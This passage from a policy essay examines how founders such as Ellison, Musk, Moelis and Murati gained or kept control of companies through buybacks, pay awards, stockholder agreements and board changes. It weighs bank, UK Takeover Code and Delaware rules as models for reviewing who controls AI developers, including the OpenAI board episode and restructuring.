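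Ellison's 40.6 percent holding is less than a majority, but many shareholders do not vote. If he votes all his shares, he decides any question that needs a majority of the votes cast whenever turnout is below about 81 percent. The only other holder above 5 percent in 2025 was the fund manager Vanguard, with 5.3 percent.

No American regulator appears to have had to judge whether Ellison was fit to hold this much power over Oracle, because software companies face no such review. He probably would have needed one at a bank. He was below 25 percent in 2012, and a founder who drops below that level in every class seems to lose the exemption for existing controllers. Oracle's share count implies that he had passed 25 percent again by mid-2015, if he had not sold stock. As a director, and chief executive until 2014, he could hardly have claimed ignorance of the buybacks.

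A bank regulator would also have had reason to ask about Ellison's debts, because heavy debts can count against a buyer. Ellison had pledged 346 million of his shares, about 30 percent of them, as collateral for personal borrowing. If his lenders had seized and sold all the pledged shares in September 2025, his stake would have dropped to about 28 percent. None of this shows that he is unfit, and Oracle reported that board committees oversee the pledges. But those committees answer to a board on which Ellison sits, and he has 40.6 percent of the shareholder votes that elect it.

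Oracle's view is that one vote per share keeps its executives accountable, because voting power matches economic interest. That is a fair objection to comparing Ellison with a founder who controls a company through supervoting shares, since Ellison would bear about 40 percent of the loss if he ran Oracle badly. The shareholders who sold in the buybacks also chose to sell, and got cash. But a fit-and-proper test is meant to protect the public, and matching votes to ownership protects other shareholders more than it protects the public.

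Buybacks may be a minor route to control at AI developers for now, since companies spending heavily on computing are more likely to issue shares than to retire them. Even Oracle's share count has begun to rise again. Oracle's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) reports 2,880 million shares in June 2026, which would put Ellison at about 40.2 percent if he still held the same number of shares. Conversions and non-voting stock seem more relevant to companies that are issuing shares, because a founder can benefit from them while the company is raising money.

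### The UK's 30 percent rule

The UK deals with the same problem through its Takeover Code, which governs bids for companies quoted on its markets. Under Rule 9, someone who acquires 30 percent or more of the voting rights must offer to buy out all the other shareholders in cash. The same applies to someone who already has between 30 and 50 percent and acquires more. The offer must normally at least match the highest price the person paid in the previous 12 months. A holder with over 50 percent can generally buy more shares without making an offer.

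An increase caused by a buyback counts as an acquisition here too, but the Code treats insiders and outsiders differently. The Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, set out the current wording in *Instrument 2025/1* (2025), which took effect on February 4, 2026. The Panel normally excuses an outside shareholder whom a buyback lifts past 30 percent. Its earlier consultation paper, *Dual class share structures, IPOs and share buybacks* (2025), calls this shareholder an "innocent bystander" because they took no part in the company's decision. They lose the excuse if they bought shares when they had reason to believe a specific buyback was coming. The company must also announce the highest percentage the shareholder might reach.

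This automatic exemption does not cover directors, people acting in concert with them, or shareholders who have appointed someone to the board. The Panel will normally waive the requirement to bid for them only if independent shareholders approve the waiver before the buyback. The company may not carry out a buyback that would force such a person to bid unless that person has the waiver. The waiver expires with the shareholders' authority for the buyback, so a company that continues buying back shares needs a new waiver each time the authority is renewed.

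If the holder in the first example were a director of a UK-quoted company, a buyback of 80 million shares would take them only to 25 percent and need no waiver. A buyback of 234 million would take them just past 30 percent, and the holders of the other 770 million shares would vote on it first. A director in Ellison's position would have needed the other shareholders' consent to pass 30 percent, and again at each renewal for as long as buybacks kept raising his percentage. They might well have agreed every time, since buybacks are often popular, but someone other than Oracle's board would have had to approve his growing control.

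Conversions now come under the Code as well. The Panel's consultation paper gives the example of a shareholder whose votes rise from 15 percent to about 33 percent when a founder's ten-vote shares become ordinary ones. The increase counts as an acquisition, but the Panel will normally excuse the shareholder from bidding unless the conversion happened because a time limit on the extra votes ran out, or the shareholder bought shares when they had reason to expect the conversion. The Panel can also grant an exemption in advance if the company discloses the possible increase when it lists. The founder who went from 41.0 to 52.6 percent would therefore have crossed a Code threshold, but might well be excused from bidding.

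The Code is stricter than Regulation Y about insiders in a buyback and more relaxed about outsiders. Under Regulation Y, Berkshire had to file fingerprints because of a hundredth of a percentage point, while a bank's founders can often add to their holdings without notice. The British approach seems better suited to the problem of insiders who increase their control.

The waiver vote protects shareholders' chance of a cash offer, but nobody has to check whether the person gaining control is honest or competent. Shareholders could reasonably approve a founder whom a fitness examiner would reject, if they expected the founder to make them money. The Code also generally applies only once a company's shares begin trading. A founder who receives supervoting shares, or a single special share with a decisive vote, before the listing does not have to make a bid or get a waiver. The company only has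 to disclose the arrangement in its listing document. If it issued the same special share the day after listing, the founder would normally have to make an offer for the whole company unless the Panel granted a waiver.

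## Can a pay award give an executive control?

Larry Ellison's voting power at Oracle grew because the company retired other people's shares. A pay award can do the same by adding to the executive's own shares. Most awards are far too small to matter for control. But Tesla has twice granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, an award equal to about 12 percent of its stock, and the chair of its board has said that the second one is meant to give him more votes.

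### The 2018 award

In January 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk options on about 304 million shares, adjusted for later share splits. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so these carried no votes until Musk exercised them. They came in twelve tranches, each of which unlocked when Tesla reached a higher market value and met a revenue or profit target. According to Tesla, 73 percent of shareholders without a personal stake in the award approved it.

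Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over Elon Musk's pay award. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Tornetta v. Musk* that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder, although he had only about 22 percent of the votes when the board made the award. O'Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*, explains that Musk therefore had to show that the award, initially valued at around $56 billion, was entirely fair to Tesla. The court found that he had not, and cancelled it.

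Tesla asked its shareholders to ratify the award in June 2024, and about 72 percent of the votes cast by people other than Musk and his brother were in favor. The shareholders also agreed to move Tesla's legal home from Delaware to Texas. In December 2024, the Chancery court ruled that the vote could not undo its judgment.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation of Musk's pay award on December 19, 2025. Musk had already done the work, so a court could not put both sides back where they had started, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) explains. The court reinstated the whole award and gave the plaintiff $1 in damages, but did not decide whether the award had been fair. It also left open many questions about who counts as a controlling stockholder, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses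 Court of Chancery’s Rescission*.

The lawsuit led a judge to examine how Musk gained his votes, which no regulator had done. But the judge was deciding whether Tesla had treated its shareholders fairly, and would have had no reason to object if Musk had been unfit to run the company but fairly paid. Someone with nine shares can bring a case like this only if lawyers expect the fee to be worth the risk, and the next plaintiff may find it harder to hire them. The Delaware Supreme Court cut the $345 million fee that the trial court had awarded to Tornetta's lawyers, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025).

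### Musk's demand for 25 percent

In January 2024, about two weeks before the Chancery court ruled, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes. He described that share as enough to be influential while still letting others overrule him. Without it, he wrote, he would prefer to build products elsewhere. He had founded xAI the year before, so shareholders had reason to take him seriously.

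Musk sold some of his Tesla stock, partly to pay for Twitter in 2022, so a large award would in effect replace the votes he gave up.

Tesla's board first responded in August 2025, while the Delaware appeal was pending, with an interim award of 96 million restricted shares (Boardroom Alpha, *CEO Pay*, 2025). Restricted shares are real shares that the holder cannot sell and may have to give back. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026) reports that the interim award was later voided. In September the board granted a much larger award. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, told Bloomberg in October that "it is about voting influence", according to a transcript filed by Tesla.

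### The 2025 award

The new award consists of 423,743,904 restricted shares in twelve equal tranches. To earn each tranche, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to a set level and meet one more operational goal than the previous one required. The first requires a value of $2 trillion and one goal, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all twelve. Tesla was worth about $1.1 trillion when the board made the grant. Four of the goals concern products: 20 million vehicles, 10 million subscriptions to its driving software, a million robots and a million robotaxis. The other eight are targets for profit before interest, tax and some other costs, and the last three each require $400 billion in a separate year. To earn the last two tranches, Musk must also produce a succession plan that the board accepts.

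Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that shareholders backed the award on November 6, 2025, by 1,892 million votes to 565 million, or 77 percent in favor. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two largest firms that advise investors on how to vote, had recommended rejecting it, according to the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). If Musk voted his own shares for the award, as Texas law seems to have allowed, a little over 70 percent of the other votes were in favor.

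How much voting power he would gain depends on whether he also exercises the 2018 options. He owned about 410 million shares in late 2025, not counting the two 2025 awards.

| | Musk's votes (millions) | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Shares he owned in late 2025 | 410 | 12.7% |
| After exercising all the 2018 options | 714 | 20.2% |
| After also earning 7 tranches of the 2025 award | 961 | 25.4% |
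| After earning all 12 | 1,138 | 28.7% |

These rough figures start from the 3,752 million shares that Tesla (2026) reported in January, which seem to include both 2025 awards, and leave out the voided award. They also assume that Musk sells no shares and Tesla issues no others. On these assumptions, he would pass his 25 percent target with the seventh tranche, when Tesla was worth $5 trillion. Without the 2018 options, the whole new award would take him only to about 22.8 percent, so the Delaware Supreme Court's decision greatly affects his voting power.

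As with Ellison, low turnout would help Musk. If shareholders cast three-quarters of all votes, roughly the turnout on the 2025 award, he would need about 40 percent of the other votes cast to win if he held 12.7 percent of all votes, and about 19 percent if he held 28.7 percent.

The award might leave Musk with slightly less than that. When the shares vest, he must either pay Tesla $334.09 for each one, the share price on the day of the grant, or give up shares of equal value. Paying cash for the whole award would take about $142 billion. If Tesla were then worth $8.5 trillion and he paid in shares, he would give up about 16 percent of the award and end up with about 27.5 percent of the votes, before subtracting any shares given up to pay tax.

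Musk could also earn tranches without meeting the operational goals. If something outside Tesla's control, such as a new regulation, substantially hurt its chances of meeting one of the three newer product goals (all except the vehicle target), he could earn tranches from September 2028 on market value alone, provided Tesla sustained that value for a year. The operational goals also no longer apply if someone takes Tesla over, and a merger with SpaceX could bring him the votes he wants without his meeting any milestone, according to Kirkham (2026), *Musk’s pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*.

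EconoTimes reports that Musk unlocked no equity in 2025. In November 2026 Kirkham still called Tesla a trillion-dollar company, which suggests that Musk had not earned the first tranche by then either. At the annual meeting on December 3, 2026, shareholders re-elected Musk as a director for three years and approved 2025 executive pay in an advisory vote, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026).

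### Why an award is hard to treat as a purchase

A purchase of control usually has a seller, a price and a closing date, and a regulator can require notice before that date. Tesla's award has no seller because the board created the shares, which diluted every other shareholder a little. Musk also gains power over the shares in stages.

| Stage | Date | What Musk gets |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | September 3, 2025 | A promise of shares, subject to approval |
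| Issue | After the shareholder vote and the premerger waiting period | Shares whose votes he does not yet control |
| Earning a tranche | When the board certifies the milestones | The power to vote that tranche as he chooses |
| Vesting | March 2033, or September 2035 for tranches earned after September 2030 | Ownership without the risk of forfeiture |

Until Musk earns a tranche, Tesla's corporate secretary votes the shares in that tranche in the same proportions as the other shareholders vote theirs. The OCC asks for a similar proxy from bank investors who want to avoid being treated as controllers. The unearned shares cannot swing an ordinary vote, but because they are always voted, they might help pass a proposal that needs a fixed percentage of all outstanding stock.

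Musk can vote a tranche as soon as he earns it, which may be more than six years before it vests and he fully owns the shares. He would lose those votes if he left before vesting, unless Tesla dismissed him without cause or he died or became disabled. Disinterested members of Tesla's board, on which he also sits, decide when he gets the votes.

A rule for AI developers would therefore have to specify which stage counts. A regulator that reviewed the award at the grant would be judging Musk in 2025 for power he might gain in 2034 or never. One that waited until vesting would act years after he had begun to use the votes. Review when he earns a tranche fits best, but the regulator might have to conduct twelve reviews.

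The bank rules probably treat an award of voting shares as an acquisition, but most of this award might still escape review. A chief executive with 12.7 percent of a listed bank would probably have needed approval already. The exemption for approved holders would then normally cover the rise to 28.7 percent, so nobody would have to consider how many people could still stop him.

### What constrains a pay award?

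According to Tesla's proxy statement, reproduced in PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*, Texas law required no shareholder vote on the award, but Nasdaq requires listed companies to put equity pay plans to shareholders. An unlisted AI developer has no exchange rule to satisfy, so its board would need investors' consent only if their contracts or the company's charter required it.

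Securities law also requires listed companies to disclose large awards, and that requirement worked well here. Shareholders could read every milestone, the voting arrangement and the board's reasons before they voted. The board argued that Tesla had to keep and motivate Musk, and Denholm stressed that he would get nothing unless he met the milestones, which would also make other investors much richer. Those are good reasons to vote yes. But Musk had also said that he might build AI elsewhere if he did not get the voting power he wanted, so shareholders who feared losing him had reason to approve more than they would otherwise have liked.

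Lawsuits are a weaker constraint than they were in 2018. Tesla's bylaws now let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3 percent of the stock, about 113 million shares worth roughly $38 billion on the day of the grant. Tornetta's nine shares would have been worth about $3,000. A shareholder proposal to repeal the threshold won only a quarter of the votes for and against in November 2025. Large funds could still meet the threshold, alone or together, but many of them had just voted for the award.

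### When an executive has to file

Premerger law can apply to pay awards. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers acquisitions of voting shares whether or not the person pays for them, and counts the total value of the shares they would hold afterwards. A modest award can therefore require a filing if the executive already has a large holding. Restricted shares generally count when the company issues them, and options when the executive exercises them.

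Richard Fairbank, the chief executive of the bank Capital One, received about 100,000 of its shares as part of his pay in March 2018, and did not file or wait before acquiring them. He agreed to a $637,950 penalty in 2021, according to the FTC's *United States of America, Plaintiff v. Richard D. Fairbank, Defendant*. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Capital One CEO Richard Fairbank Over Stock Awards* reports that the agency had warned him about earlier failures in 1999 and 2004. His law firm took responsibility for the error and paid the whole penalty.

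Fairbank's case is a counterexample to the claim that acquisition rules miss insiders. He received the shares from his employer, a company he had founded. The bank rules did not require a notice, because his stake was far below 10 percent. Premerger law applied to him because its threshold is a dollar amount. An executive could reach the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million with about 400,000 Tesla shares at the grant-date price, or roughly 0.01 percent of the company.

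But the penalty was well under 1 percent of the value of Fairbank's holding, and the complaint alleged only that he had not filed the paperwork or observed the waiting period. The filing threshold would also be a poor trigger for a fitness review, because it is low enough to cover many executives with no prospect of control.

Musk's 2025 award went through the same process. He and Tesla had to file with the FTC and the Justice Department, and Tesla could not issue the shares until the waiting period ended. The award raised a real competition question, because Musk also controlled xAI while Tesla was developing its own AI. But the agencies reviewed all twelve tranches at once, before he had earned any, and did not have to consider whether he should hold 29 percent of Tesla's votes.

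### SpaceX's awards

Musk's awards at SpaceX are tied to even more distant goals. One offers him a billion restricted Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the award is split into 15 parts of about 67 million shares each. To receive all of it, Musk must raise SpaceX's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, according to a second Fortune (2026) article. Another award of 300 million shares, which replaced one he had held at xAI, depends partly on building data centers in space.

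He doesn't need either award to control SpaceX. He had about 85 percent of its votes before it listed, and Class B holders can elect a majority of the board. The awards would mainly protect him against dilution. Each new Class B share would let SpaceX issue ten more ordinary shares to other people without bringing him any closer to losing his majority. If he earned the whole Mars award, SpaceX could issue ten billion ordinary shares this way.

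SpaceX made these awards before it went public, so public shareholders never voted on them. Investors could read the terms in the prospectus and decide not to buy.

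## Can a founder gain control by contract?

Pay awards like Musk's increase a founder's control by adding votes. A founder with few votes can also control a company if it has promised not to act without the founder's consent. Such a promise is usually in a stockholder agreement. In the older kind, shareholders agree with one another on how to vote their shares. In the newer kind, the company also signs and accepts limits on what its board may do.

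### The Moelis agreement

Ken Moelis founded the investment bank Moelis & Company in 2007 and took it public in April 2014. One day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him and three entities connected to him. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery later had to rule on it. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, lists 18 kinds of decision that the board could not make without Moelis's prior approval. Among them were:

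- borrowing or investing more than $20 million;
- issuing any preferred stock, or shares with 3 percent or more of the votes;
- appointing or removing a senior officer;
- adopting the annual budget;
- merging or liquidating the company;
- amending the charter or bylaws, or changing the company's name.

Moelis could also choose candidates for a majority of the board, which could have no more than 11 seats. The company had to nominate his candidates, the board had to recommend them to shareholders, and if one of them left, Moelis chose the replacement.

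He kept these rights as long as he owned about 4.46 million shares and at least 5 percent of the ordinary stock (counting partnership units that convert into it). He would also lose them if he died, lost his job through neglect or incapacity, or was convicted of certain felonies. The felony condition is a minimal fit-and-proper test, which the company and its founder wrote themselves.

The agreement made little difference at first, because Moelis had 96.8 percent of the votes after the listing. It mattered more as he sold shares. His voting power fell below half in February 2021, and by early 2024 he had 40.4 percent of the votes and about 6.5 percent of the equity. The New York Stock Exchange no longer classed the company as controlled, and Moelis waived his right to a board majority three years in a row so that the company could meet the stricter rules. But the board still needed his consent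 for all 18 kinds of decision, so the contract mostly let him keep control that his votes alone would no longer have given him.

### A veto that outlasts the votes

Suppose that Tarn lists its shares without issuing new ones, and promises Ines that while she owns at least 5 percent of the company, it will not merge, issue shares or replace its chief executive without her consent. Her supervoting shares become ordinary shares when she sells them or after ten years, whichever comes first.

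| | Ines's shares (of 100) | Voting power | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 20 | 71.4% | Yes |
| After selling 10 | 10 | 52.6% | Yes |
| After selling 5 more | 5 | 34.5% | Yes |
| After ten years | 5 | 5.0% | Yes |
| After selling 1 more | 4 | 4.0% | No |

In the fourth row, the other shareholders have 95 percent of the votes and can replace every director, but the new directors still cannot sell Tarn or change its chief executive unless Ines agrees. A rule that applies when someone's share of the votes rises past 10 or 25 percent would not cover her, since her percentage only falls. An outsider who bought five shares and negotiated the same promise would also stay below both thresholds.

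A veto gives its holder less control than a majority does. Ines, for example, can block a new chief executive but cannot install one. Moelis & Company made a similar point in court, but Laster was unconvinced. He reasoned that someone who can refuse almost everything a board proposes is much like a board reviewing its managers' proposals. I find that persuasive for the 18 consent rights in that case, but less so for Ines, who has three.

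Moelis's rights would plausibly count as control under the bank statute, which defines control to include the power to direct management or policies. But signing such an agreement transfers no voting stock, so it would probably not start a review under the Change in Bank Control Act. The Bank Holding Company Act might have reached Moelis because he held many of his rights through a partnership, but Ines could avoid it by signing in her own name. Congress could close much of this gap for AI developers by requiring notice from anyone about to gain control, defined to include the power to direct a developer's management, however they gained it.

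### The 2024 ruling

A pension fund that had owned Moelis shares since 2014 sued in March 2023. It relied on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board runs the company or oversees those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The stockholder agreement was not part of the charter.

The company replied that every contract limits what a board can do. An exclusive supply contract stops a company from buying elsewhere, and lenders often restrict dividends. Laster answered that those limits serve a commercial deal, whereas this agreement had no commercial deal behind it and existed to settle who would govern the company. A regulator who wanted to review contractual control would need a similar distinction to avoid examining every bank that lends to an AI developer.

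On February 23, 2024, Laster held that the 18 consent requirements, taken together, violated section 141(a). He did not decide whether a shorter list would have been lawful. He also struck down the cap on the board's size, the duties to recommend Moelis's candidates and to fill vacancies with his choices, and his right to seats on committees. Moelis could still name candidates, and the company could still promise to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected.

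The ruling left founders other ways to gain such rights. Laster noted that Moelis could have lawfully obtained most of them through the charter, or through a new class of preferred stock consisting of a single golden share. Laster objected to the document Moelis had used, and nobody had asked the court whether Moelis was a suitable person to have this much power.

### Section 122(18) and its limits

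Delaware's legislature responded within five months by adding section 122(18). The governor signed it on July 17, 2024, and it took effect on August 1. It also covers older contracts, except those already in litigation, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The Moelis case therefore continued under the old law.

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* lets a company make contracts with current or prospective shareholders despite section 141(a). The company may agree to restrict its own actions or to seek someone's consent before acting, and it may promise that its directors will or will not do something.

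The company must get something in return, but the board decides how much is enough. A shareholder's promise to take or avoid some action can count. A term is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the charter or would be illegal in a charter. But the section sets no minimum stake or expiry date, and does not require a shareholder vote or publication.

The charter limit may protect shareholders less than it appears to, because an agreement like Moelis's also gives the founder a veto over charter amendments. Shareholders could in principle amend the charter to forbid founder vetoes, which would seem to make the vetoes unenforceable, but the founder could use the veto over amendments to block that change.

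### What did the Delaware Supreme Court decide?

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's judgment on January 20, 2026, holding that the fund had sued too late. It did not hold that the Moelis agreement was valid.

The decision depended on whether the provisions were void or voidable. A void act has no legal effect from the start, so a challenger can attack it at any time. A voidable act stands unless a court annuls it, and the company can defend it by showing that the challenger waited unreasonably long, a defense called laches. Laster had treated the provisions as void. The justices held that even if the provisions violated section 141(a), they were only voidable, because the company could have lawfully reached the same result through its charter.

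The company could therefore use the defense of laches. The fund's claim arose when the company signed the agreement in April 2014, after describing it in the listing prospectus. The court borrowed a three-year limit from another Delaware statute and found that the fund's suit, filed almost nine years later, came too late. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the idea that the agreement was a continuing wrong, which would have kept the claim from expiring, and cancelled the $6 million in fees awarded to the fund's lawyers.

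The justices did not decide whether Laster's reading of section 141(a) was correct. That question now matters mostly for contracts already in court by August 2024. Shareholders can still challenge a particular use of a founder's rights, such as a refusal to let the board dismiss an officer. But Cooley expects the decision to make it harder to challenge the terms themselves (*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred*, 2026).

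The three-year limit suits agreements of this kind poorly. Moelis held a majority of the votes until nearly seven years after the listing, so his vetoes added little to his power until long after the three years had ended.

### Goosehead's founders

Goosehead Insurance is a second case of control by contract, even though each of its shares has one vote. Mark and Robyn Jones founded the business in 2003 and took it public in 2018. Under an agreement made at the listing, the Joneses and a few other early owners kept a list of vetoes and could choose the nominees for a majority of board seats and for chair, as long as they together held 10 percent of the stock. They have since sold enough shares to lose their majority of the votes.

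In September 2022 Goosehead appointed the Joneses' 30-year-old son as chief financial officer. The share price fell by more than 21 percent in a day, and a shareholder sued. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) approved a settlement in June 2026 under which the early owners gave up their veto over hiring and firing senior officers. The board can also override the remaining vetoes if it reasonably decides that its legal duties to the company and its shareholders require this. It must normally hear the owners' objections first, and they can contest its decision in court.

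The settlement gave back some of the board's power, but the early owners kept the right to name nominees for a majority of the seats. Getting the settlement took almost four years and required a shareholder to sue. Laster thought the same complaint would not have had merit under the Supreme Court's new test, and could support a settlement only because the law was different when the shareholder filed it.

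### Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder

Delaware adopted a statutory definition of a controlling stockholder in 2025. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a person qualifies in any of three ways:

- by holding a majority of the votes in the election of directors;
- by having the right, "by contract or otherwise", to cause the election of nominees of their choice who make up a majority of the board or hold a majority of its votes;
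- by having power equivalent to a majority holder's, through at least a third of the votes together with the power to manage the business.

The second test needs no minimum stake, so it suits contractual control better than a percentage threshold does. But a veto alone meets none of the three tests. The definition gives mixed results when applied to some of the people and bodies discussed so far.

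| Holder | Stake | Other power | Controlling stockholder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines after ten years | 5% of votes | Three vetoes | No |
| Musk at Tesla in 2018 | About 22% of votes | Ran the company | Probably not |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of the company | Appoints and removes all directors | Yes |
| Ken Moelis in early 2024 | 40.4% of votes | Ran the company, 18 consent rights | Probably |

The second row shows that the definition is narrower than the one judges had used, because the Chancery court treated Musk as Tesla's controller when he held 22 percent.

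Delaware wrote the definition for lawsuits in which shareholders claim that a conflicted deal favored the company's controller, such as when the company buys a business from the controller. The 2025 statute protects such a deal if an independent committee of directors approves it, if disinterested shareholders approve it by a majority of votes cast, or if it is fair. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals unless it is fair. According to Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court*, the court unanimously upheld the statute, including its application to past deals, on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*.

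Delaware does not require people to notify an official when they become controlling stockholders, and no official then examines them. Whether someone is a controlling stockholder comes up when a company plans a conflicted deal or a shareholder sues over one. A founder who never does business with the company could control it for decades without a court considering whether they do.

### Mira Murati's board vote

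The clearest reported case at an AI developer is Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded. In spring 2025 The Information reported that documents for a $2 billion funding round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. She would have five of nine votes on a board of five and eight of fifteen on a board of eight, so investors could not outvote her by adding directors. According to Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, this amounts to a veto over decisions such as accepting a takeover offer or firing executives. Her majority would also let her pass proposals.

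Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, adds that the founding team would have shares with 100 votes each. If all other shares had one vote, the team would need just under 1 percent of the company for a majority of votes. Prospective investors saw these terms, but the final contracts may differ, and the company declined to comment.

Delaware law allows a director to have extra votes only if the charter provides for them, so if Thinking Machines Lab is a Delaware company, Murati's extra votes would have to be in its charter. She would not need to buy any shares to get them. A rule copied from bank regulation might require a lead investor to give notice for buying a quarter of a new class of shares, but it would not require notice from Murati, who could outvote that investor's directors on every question.

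Investors disagreed about how widely such terms would spread. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that the extra vote solves a real problem, because investors gain board seats with each funding round and can end up controlling the board. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures expected few investors to accept it, because it leaves the other directors with no real say over questions such as when to sell the company. There is little public evidence about contractual rights at other AI developers, partly because some agreements, including Anthropic's trust and voting agreements, remain unpublished.

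Investors can also sometimes take such rights back, because a company that performs poorly may have to accept more conventional terms in its next funding round. But they do this to protect their money. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained that even if Murati's business failed, a backer could expect a large company to hire her team for roughly what investors had put in. That makes her control an acceptable risk for an investor, but it has little bearing on whether she should have the final say over a powerful AI system.

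## Can the boards and trusts meant to check founders be changed from inside?

Ken Moelis's vetoes limited what a board could do to a founder, while OpenAI and Anthropic have arrangements meant to limit founders. At each company, a separate body with a duty to a public mission chooses most or all of the directors, who can dismiss the founders. This check fails if founders can replace the people in that body or rewrite its powers, and neither requires buying shares.

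### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its six directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no seat on the board. On Friday, November 17, four of the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company.

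OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but their decision lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

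By November 22 Altman had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Only D'Angelo remained from the six-member board that had controlled OpenAI a week earlier. Altman regained a seat in March 2024.

No shares changed hands, so an acquisition trigger would have missed all of this. Who gained control is less clear. The new directors had the same legal power to dismiss Altman as the old ones, but everyone now knew that nearly all of OpenAI's staff might leave if they used it. Altman's influence had grown even though he had lost his vote on the board.

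A prior-approval rule might not have helped either. American bank regulators normally get 60 days to examine a buyer. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's approval to replace its directors, the old board would have stayed in office during the review, and most of the employees might have left for Microsoft before it ended.

A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) argues that the directors' attempt to protect safety made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left. This argument assumes that the directors fired Altman over safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety, but the firm was working for the directors who had replaced the ones it was reviewing. Later that year, Toner and McCauley argued that AI companies' self-governance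 cannot reliably withstand the pressure for profit.

### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, but its control comes from a separate special share. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explain that this Class N share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. It also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the company's charter does not define. (Anthropic's Class N shares are a different thing, and carry no votes.)

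Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent and still choose the board. They mean this as a warning to investors, but it also means that new share issues, buybacks and pay awards do not weaken the Foundation's control. Anyone who wants to weaken the Foundation as a check has to replace the people on its own board or persuade them.

OpenAI could not restructure without dealing with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, because the nonprofit's control of a very valuable business was a charitable asset. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for about a year and a half. The office examined OpenAI's first plan and then a revised one, and negotiated concessions.

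The review probably changed the outcome. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general.

OpenAI's restructuring is a counterexample to the claim that nobody reviews internal shifts in control. Officials examined the change and obtained conditions, even though no outside buyer was taking over. They could do so only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic did not, so their founders faced no such review. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta was also examining whether charitable assets would serve their purpose, which is a different question from whether Altman or anyone else was fit to control OpenAI.

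### Which changes the attorneys general restricted

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta on October 27, 2025, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced her own conditions a day later. Together, the memorandum and her conditions restrict several ways insiders could weaken the Foundation.

| Internal change | What the conditions do |
|---|---|
| Taking away the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors | Bar it |
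| Putting the chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee on the company's board | Bar it |
| Filling the Foundation's board with the company's own directors | Require at least two directors, including that chair, who sit only on the Foundation's board, within a year |
| Letting the company's directors weigh profit in decisions on safety and security | Bar it |
| Making other significant changes to corporate governance | Require advance notice to Delaware's attorney general |

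With advance notice, Jennings would learn of a change before it happened and could object or go to court, but OpenAI would not have to wait for her approval, as a bank's buyer must wait for a regulator's. Neither official appears to have kept a right to accept or reject individual directors, although replacing directors is how control of OpenAI shifted in 2023.

In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy reported that Bonta's office was still investigating OpenAI despite the conditions, and that it had confirmed this in response to a public records request.

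### How OpenAI had complied a year later

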